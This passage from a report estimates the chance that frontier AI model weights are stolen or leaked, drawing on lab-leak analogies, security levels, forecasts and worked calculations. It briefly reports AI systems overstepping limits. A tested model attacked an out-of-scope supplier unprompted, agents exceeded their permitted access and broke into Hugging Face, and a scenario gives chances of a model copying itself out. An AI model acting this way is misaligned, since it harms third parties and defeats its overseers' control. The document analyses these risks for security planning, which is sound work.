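If the five are somewhere between SL2 and SL3, the invented table would give them between 3.7% and 12.6% a year. The range is wide because the reports on developers' security levels are vague, and it would be wider if the success chances were also given as ranges.

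### Evidence that attacks are getting easier

RAND categorizes attackers mostly by how many people and how much time and money they have. AI models that can find and exploit software flaws would let a small team do the work of a larger one, in effect moving an attacker up a category without a bigger budget. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the 2024 definitions unchanged, so the budgets don't account for this help.

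According to Nevo, a person controlled each of the roughly 200 intrusions in the SolarWinds attack by hand. Automating that labour could let a similar group pursue many more of its targets.

Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. Thiergart said in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that people had regarded this as a fairly high bar. In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, according to the model's system card. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra became the first to reach the next and highest level, "Critical", in September. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, that level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human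 help.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that results on its cyber tasks were running ahead of the earlier trend. In September it published tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model attacked a supplier in 29.2% of runs in a simulated environment, although nobody had asked it to and the supplier was outside the permitted targets, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

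That comparison mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do unprompted, and a thief cares mainly about the first. Most thieves also can't use Astra in that form, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and OpenAI has limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. This restriction makes the weights more valuable to steal, since whoever holds them can remove the refusals. A successful theft could therefore raise the hazard at other developers, while also prompting them to improve their security.

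It would be a mistake to assume that the hazard grows as fast as AI capability. The same AI Security Institute publication estimated that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles about every 4.2 months, which is a factor of seven a year. A theft hazard that started at 1% a year and grew that fast would reach almost four exfiltrations per developer in the fourth year (own arithmetic). But the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into successful thefts, and someone still has to decide to attack.

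Evidence about that decision is harder to find. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that Chinese cyber activity rose by 150% in 2024. CrowdStrike counts what it detects, so the figure may overstate the change in the threat, as the rise in American laboratory reports between 2004 and 2010 probably did. The figure also covers all industries.

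American agencies have been more specific about Chinese demand for the abilities of frontier models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes these campaigns as the core of the companies' AI development strategy and says the Chinese government likely knows about them.

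The advisory is about distillation, so it doesn't show that anyone tried to take weights. Distillation may even make theft less likely, because a company that can get much of what it wants by querying a model has less need for a risky break-in. If American developers succeed in blocking distillation, some companies could try to steal the weights instead.

A thief might also prefer a model's training methods to its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights and consider them harder to protect than weights, since an employee can give one away in conversation. So demand for American AI could rise sharply while the hazard of weight theft rose only a little.

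### Evidence that defences are improving

Developers have begun to spend more on security and sometimes to accept delays for it. In August 2026, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, a person familiar with the matter told The Indian Express. Anthropic postponed a training run by more than a month, also to protect weights.

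Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the software used to train and run models was "shockingly insecure" and fell short even of ordinary practice elsewhere. That was alarming in 2024, but it also means that developers at the lower levels could gain a lot from measures that other industries already know how to take. In the invented table, going from SL2 to SL3 removes more than two-thirds of the risk.

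The size of frontier models also helps, because large files make an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block, and RAND expected the files to keep growing. Nearly all of its experts also favoured confidential computing, which protects the weights even while the chips are using them. They thought it feasible in the near term, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use.

Work on the highest level has started. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, since these take years to plan. Thiergart thought the effort was about three years late. Parts of it would also be unpopular, because separating information the way secret government work normally does would slow research too much for companies in a race.

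Competition is the main reason to doubt that defences will keep pace. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He is one former employee of one company, and he left before OpenAI's reassignment of engineers. But all five developers have an incentive to put speed first, since each would bear all of the losses from a delay but only part of the harm if its model were stolen and misused.

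People disagree about how much security developers need. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another forum post, argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models because criminals might steal them. A developer could meet that standard and still have a high chance of losing its weights to a state.

An estimator has to choose a yearly growth factor for the hazard, because this evidence doesn't determine one. Halving the hazard every year seems too optimistic, because OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in seven months, while the strongest defences are still years away. For the hazard to double every year, attackers would have to put much more effort into stealing weights, and there is little public evidence of that. A factor of 1.5 is a defensible middle value. It raises the probability from 18%, for a constant hazard of 1%, to 33% (own arithmetic). An estimator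 should also show the results for factors of 0.5, 1 and 2.

### AI agents as insiders

The developers' own models may open a route to the weights that has no counterpart in a laboratory. Developers give AI agents access to internal systems, and agents at several companies have already gone beyond what they were allowed to do. A pathogen can infect a worker, but no one gives it access to the laboratory's systems or responsibility for maintaining them.

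Thiergart argues that security teams should treat such systems as a new kind of insider that may act more autonomously than those they are used to handling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at frontier companies increasingly worry that an internal AI tool might reveal restricted information to employees who aren't cleared for it, or that an outsider might tamper with a model so that it leaks secrets later.

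RAND's categories don't fit these agents well, because a capable agent could have both an insider's access and a professional team's technical skill. A human insider in OC3 has little skill compared with a professional team, which starts without access. Some defences against human insiders should still work, such as limiting how much data can leave a server. Requiring a second person's approval should also work, provided that person doesn't rely on another agent to do the checking.

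In the formula, agents need a term of their own:

rate of exfiltration = rate of accidental loss + rate of theft by people + rate of loss through agents

No exfiltration through an agent is publicly known, and there is no older record to take a rate from. The four years of developer experience are also a poor guide, because agents had little access at the start of that period and have a great deal now. Zero is certainly too low a value for the term, so an estimator who can't put a number on it should say that the total leaves it out.

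## Checking the result and reporting it

### A complete estimate for the five developers

We want to estimate the probability that weights are exfiltrated from at least one of the five developers in the four years from November 2026, whether or not anyone finds out. We again assume that each developer has 1,000 people with access, and we use the four years before November 2026 as the historical record.

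Leaks and thefts need separate rates because the laboratory record has little bearing on theft. For leaks, the exposure unit is the developer-year and the borrowing weight is 0.1. By Reznik's formula, that weight is right for someone who thinks accidental losses are about three times as common as laboratory infections (own arithmetic). The theft rates come from the invented attacker table and assume that all five developers are at SL3, which is the better end of the informed guesses about their security.

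| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 0.40% per developer-year, constant | Laboratory record and no AI event, with an assumed weight |
| Theft by crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | 0.5% per developer in the first year | Invented: 0.5 operations, 1% succeed |
| Theft by standard state operations (OC4) | 2.0% | Invented: 0.2 operations, 10% succeed |
| Theft by top-priority state operations (OC5) | 1.2% | Invented: 0.02 operations, 60% succeed |
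| Growth in theft | 1.5 times a year | Assumed |
| Causes that hit several developers at once | None | Assumed |
| Loss through AI agents | Left out | No record to use |

The three theft rates add up to 3.7%. The rest is own arithmetic:

expected leaks = 5 × 4 × 0.40% = 0.08

expected thefts = 5 × 3.7% × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³) = 1.50

chance of at least one exfiltration = 1 − exp(−1.58) = 79%

The chance for the first year alone is 19%. Thefts make up 95% of the expected events, and every theft input is invented or assumed, so the 79% figure mainly illustrates how the parts combine.

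The record allows one check on the estimate. If theft had been growing by the same factor before November 2026, the five developers would have had 0.3 expected thefts in the previous four years and a 74% chance of none. A record of no thefts is therefore compatible with the estimate, but it is also compatible with a much higher one, since the chance of no theft at SL2 would have been 36% (own arithmetic).

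The table below shows how the result changes when one choice is changed at a time. The laboratory evidence hardly affects the result, since leaving leaks out altogether lowers it only from 79% to 78%. The number of attacks matters far more, and nobody outside the developers and the intelligence agencies has good data on it.

| Choice | Alternative | Chance of at least one (79% before the change) |
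|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | A tenth as many | 21% |
| | Ten times as many | Practically 100% |
| Security of all five | SL4 | 35% |
| | SL2 | 99% |
| Shared causes | Half of each developer's risk | 61% |
| | All of it | 27% |
| Yearly change in theft | Halves | 35% |
| | Stays constant | 56% |
| | Doubles | 94% |
| Event | Counts only if it becomes public, and a quarter do | 33% |
| Source of the theft rate | Source code taken from large technology firms | 89% |
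| Unit for leaks | Access holder | 89% |
| Borrowing weight for leaks | 1 | 79% |
| | 0 | 87% |
| LLaMA | Counts as a leak | 81% |

### Asking experts about each step

Analysts can replace invented inputs with expert judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI describe a six-step method for doing this. They developed it mainly on cyberattacks that criminals carry out with the help of AI.

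1. Choose scenarios that together represent the risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick indicators, such as benchmark scores, of how much an AI model could help.
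5. Ask experts how the quantities change as the indicators rise.
6. Combine everything into a probability distribution for the total risk.

The first three quantities in step 2 would also work for estimating weight theft, since the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker gives the number of operations. The damage isn't needed to estimate whether weights are stolen or leaked.

The experts give each answer as a most likely value with an interval around it. They follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which they answer alone, discuss the group's answers, and then answer again in private. The organisers combine the second answers. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop of this kind, with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The paper gives a 34% chance that a government-led project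 will build the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. A panel on weight theft would probably be no more certain.

Murray and colleagues combine the answers using a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this many times.

A shortcut is good enough for the five developers. Suppose the number of operations could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the chance of success by a factor of four, and the effect of the trend by a factor of two, each as a 90% range. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 16. This is less than the 80 obtained by multiplying the three factors, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. The expected number of thefts is then between 0.09 and 24,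 and the chance of at least one exfiltration is between 16% and nearly 100% (own arithmetic). An estimator should report that range, and give the 79% only alongside it.

In bioterrorism, analysts have carried such a model through to a result. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

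- how many people of each educational background there are;
- what share of them could make a virus;
- what share the authorities would still stop;
- what share would try;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people would die.

He estimated the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. The probability would rise to about 1% if AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

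Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The median was 0.1% among the experts and 0.6% among the superforecasters. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis.

Some events in Righetti's model have never happened, so he built reference classes from other fields to estimate individual parameters. This borrows less than using the laboratory escape rate to estimate the whole probability of weight exfiltration. A model of weight loss could use laboratory records in the same way, perhaps to estimate how often trained staff send out material they wrongly believe is harmless. The other steps in the model would need their own evidence.

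*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* handles deliberate misuse much more simply. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific had estimated the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk, so the paper doubles the figure. Doubling the 0.40% leak rate would give the five developers a 15% chance of at least one exfiltration in four years (own arithmetic). But Gryphon was judging pathogens, which few people want to steal, and its judgement doesn't show that thefts of weights are only as common as leaks.

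### What forecasters expect

Another check is to ask people for the probability directly. On the prediction site Manifold, traders bet play money on whether something will happen, and the price gives a probability. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts.

Manifold's market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …* covers four of the five developers, leaving out SpaceXAI. It resolves as yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one proprietary model. The attack must come after the market opened, and the deadline is the end of 2026. Any proprietary model counts, even an old or minor one.

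Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights …* has stricter terms. The stolen model must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its developer must have annual revenue above $500 million. A copy from at least 70% of the way through training also counts. A government, the developer, a major security firm or a strong newspaper investigation must attribute the theft to a Russian actor before 2030. A claim by the developer or a security firm needs corroboration.

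Two Metaculus questions concern particular models. *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July …* is about whether the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took any of OpenAI's weights. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws, so the agents had considerable skill. The other question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available …* (2022), covered both leaks and hacks of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta shared with selected researchers.

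| Site | Event | Date of forecast | People | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | One of four developers announces a theft before 2027 | 9 May 2026 | 36 | 41% |
| Metaculus | Confirmation before 2027 that the agents took OpenAI weights | 9 September 2026 | 14 | 7% |
| Manifold | Public attribution of a theft to a Russian actor before 2030 | 16 December 2025 | 3 | 50% |
| Metaculus | OPT-175B becomes public through a leak or hack by 2023 | At close, 1 January 2023 | 57 | 1% (resolved no) |

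The 41% looks too high. Fewer than eight months remained, so even if every theft became public immediately, 41% would imply a theft rate of about 20% per developer-year. At that rate, the four developers would have had a 13% chance of avoiding a theft during the market's first two and a half years (own arithmetic). Two traders, both apparently automated, were betting that the probability was lower, putting it at 18% and about 25%.

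The 50% for Russia tells us almost nothing, because three people had traded and new markets on Manifold usually start at 50%.

The OPT-175B forecast was right, but Meta's next restricted model, LLaMA, spread online about two months after the question closed. A single "no" outcome isn't enough to tell whether 1% was a better forecast than 10%.

Two other Metaculus questions are closer to the worked estimate because they don't depend on a developer's announcement. *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier …* covers any theft or leak from a frontier developer before 2030, but had only six forecasters by December 2024. *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated …* is about how much computing went into training the largest model to get out, which avoids the argument over whether a model like LLaMA was frontier.

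### The AI 2027 security forecast

In the scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, AI research becomes largely automated within about two and a half years. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), describes China stealing the leading American developer's best model in early 2027, but doesn't give a probability for the theft.

Dean reports a poll from an AI security workshop in November 2024. Of 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Each person who agreed was saying only that the theft was more likely than not, so the result does not imply a 78% probability of theft. People who attend such a workshop may also worry about theft more than other experts do. The worked estimate gives a 53% chance of at least one theft by a state from the five developers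 in the three years from November 2026 (own arithmetic), so it also makes theft by a state slightly more likely than not.

Dean counts a developer as having reached the third level of weight security (SL3) if it has a 95% chance of defending against an OC3 attempt lasting under two months. The worked estimate assumed 99% at SL3, which was an invented figure. Using 95% instead would raise the four-year result from 79% to 91% (own arithmetic).

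To estimate the risk from insiders, Dean starts from spies in the Manhattan Project and assumes that about 0.5% of employees with privileged access are leaking to a rival. Ten people at a second workshop, in January 2025, gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 leading researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after screening. If the 200 were equally likely to be compromised, each would have a 0.36% chance, which implies three or four compromised people among 1,000 access holders (own arithmetic). Neither figure is a theft rate, because a compromised employee may be unable to copy weights, but both suggest that a developer with 1,000 access holders should expect to have a spy.

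The forecast also covers a route that the worked estimate omits, in which the model copies itself to outside storage. Dean puts the chance that the leading developer's best model could do this at under 1% in December 2026, 4% in August 2027 and 30% in December 2027. These are the chances that a model would succeed if it tried, and they don't cover how often it would try. They also depend on the scenario's very fast progress in hacking, including models thousands of times better at it by the end of 2027 than at the start.

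### Thefts that nobody announces

A forecast about an announcement combines three probabilities:

chance of an announcement = chance of a theft × chance that the developer notices in time × chance that it then says so

If the chance of theft is 30%, the chance that the developer notices is 50%, and the chance that it then discloses the theft is 50%, the chance of a publicly known theft is 7.5%. A 10% chance of theft and a 75% chance that the public hears of it also give 7.5%, so we can't tell from this forecast which estimate of theft is right. The forecast would also rise if new disclosure rules led developers to disclose more thefts, even if thefts became no more common.

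Estimates of the second and third factors are scarce. The ten people at the January 2025 workshop put the chance that the American government would discover within a month that a state had stolen weights at 47%. Even if the government discovers a theft, the public may not hear about it, since an intelligence agency may want to hide what it knows.

Developers may also have no duty to report a serious incident. LawAI, a legal research group, examined whether the attack on Hugging Face met a legal test for a reportable incident. The hardest condition to meet was that the attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", because it had caused little financial harm and no injuries. A quiet theft of weights could also cause no financial harm or injuries at first.

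An analyst therefore has to convert the worked estimate into the chance of an announced theft before comparing it with the market on announcements. Four developers, each with a theft rate of 3.7% a year, would have a 9% chance of at least one theft in the eight months that the market had left. If a quarter of thefts became public in time, the chance of an announcement would be about 2% (own arithmetic), far below the market's 41%. This comparison favours the market's figure, because a theft late in the year would have little time to become public.

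### Whether to publish a number at all

In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby called for a quantitative analysis of dangerous influenza research that would provide "specific calculations" (Undark, *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*). When Lipsitch presented their own estimates at a symposium that December, Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense" (letter by Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*).

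Fouchier soon published his own estimate of 33 billion years. In his reply to Klotz, he maintained that the studies posed negligible risk. "Negligible" is also an estimate, but readers can't check it without the figures behind it. Because Fouchier had published his figures, Lipsitch and Inglesby could show that he had used the wrong denominator and counted some protections twice.

Murray and colleagues make a similar case for numerical predictions about AI. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage doesn't change, analysts know they have to revise the model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong. The argument is weaker for weight theft, because the record is too short to rule out many theft rates.

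Rozell thought Fouchier had a point about expected death tolls, because a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death have the same expected toll but call for different policies. He also found the published estimates almost impossible to compare, because some were per laboratory-year and others per worker-year, and their methods for handling uncertainty differed. He wrote that putting a number on a subjective quantity "only engenders suspicion" when data are sparse and the issue is controversial. He still thought risk analysis was useful for getting experts and the public to discuss trade-offs.

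The American government commissioned the analysis that Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted. Gryphon Scientific completed the 1,021-page report in 2016. It predicted one accidental infection every three to 8.5 years at American influenza and coronavirus laboratories, each with about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic.

The report questioned whether anyone could estimate the absolute risk accurately. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who advised on the process, called the team conscientious but told Undark that the result was "essentially unauditable". Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the report, agreed that it was too complex and wondered whether two pages would have been better. Klotz, by contrast, thought there was enough data for a specific estimate, and that the risk was unacceptable even at a low probability.

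A middle position is to set bounds on the risk. Haas, a speaker at a 2016 symposium whose published summary is also called *Gain-of-Function Research*, said that the analysts could have done this even with the poor data available. For weight exfiltration, the developers' record provides an upper limit.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument relied on a record of laboratory accidents. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* contrasts such accidents with deliberate misuse, whose probability researchers have long considered very hard or impossible to estimate with confidence. Almost all of the probability in the worked estimate comes from deliberate theft, so Fouchier's objection is stronger against it than against Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument.

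An analyst can avoid much of the difficulty by publishing comparisons. Casagrande defended Gryphon's work by saying that it clarified which research was riskier. In the invented attacker table, moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts expected thefts by 77%. If the true number of attacks were ten times higher or lower for every type of attacker, the cut would still be 77% (own arithmetic), although the absolute risk would be very different. The comparison still depends on the invented success chances.

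An absolute number is worth publishing if readers can see and change the inputs. Righetti put his model online so that they could. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting weights will act on some idea of the probability anyway, so it is better off with one that others can challenge. But Fouchier could fairly call the 79% ridiculous if it were quoted without its range of 16% to practically 100%.

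### Questions to ask about an estimate

1. *What exactly has to happen?* An estimate that counts break-ins or distillation will be too high for weight exfiltration.
2. *Do the events and the exposure come from the same places?* If not, the rate can come out too low, as it did in Fouchier's first step.
3. *What is the rate per?* Counting people instead of organisations raised the one-year estimate for the five developers from 1% to 25%.
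4. *Where does theft come in?* An analyst who applies an accident rate to the total has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that thieves add nothing.
5. *Could one failure defeat several safeguards?* If so, multiplying their failure rates together makes the risk look far too small.
6. *What would the estimate have predicted for the past four years?* A rate of 1% per access holder fails this check badly.
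7. *Is it the chance of a theft or the chance of hearing about one?* Confusing the two makes a secretive industry look safe.
8. *Which inputs did someone make up, and how far does the answer move when they change?* A precise result can hide a guess that matters more than all the data.
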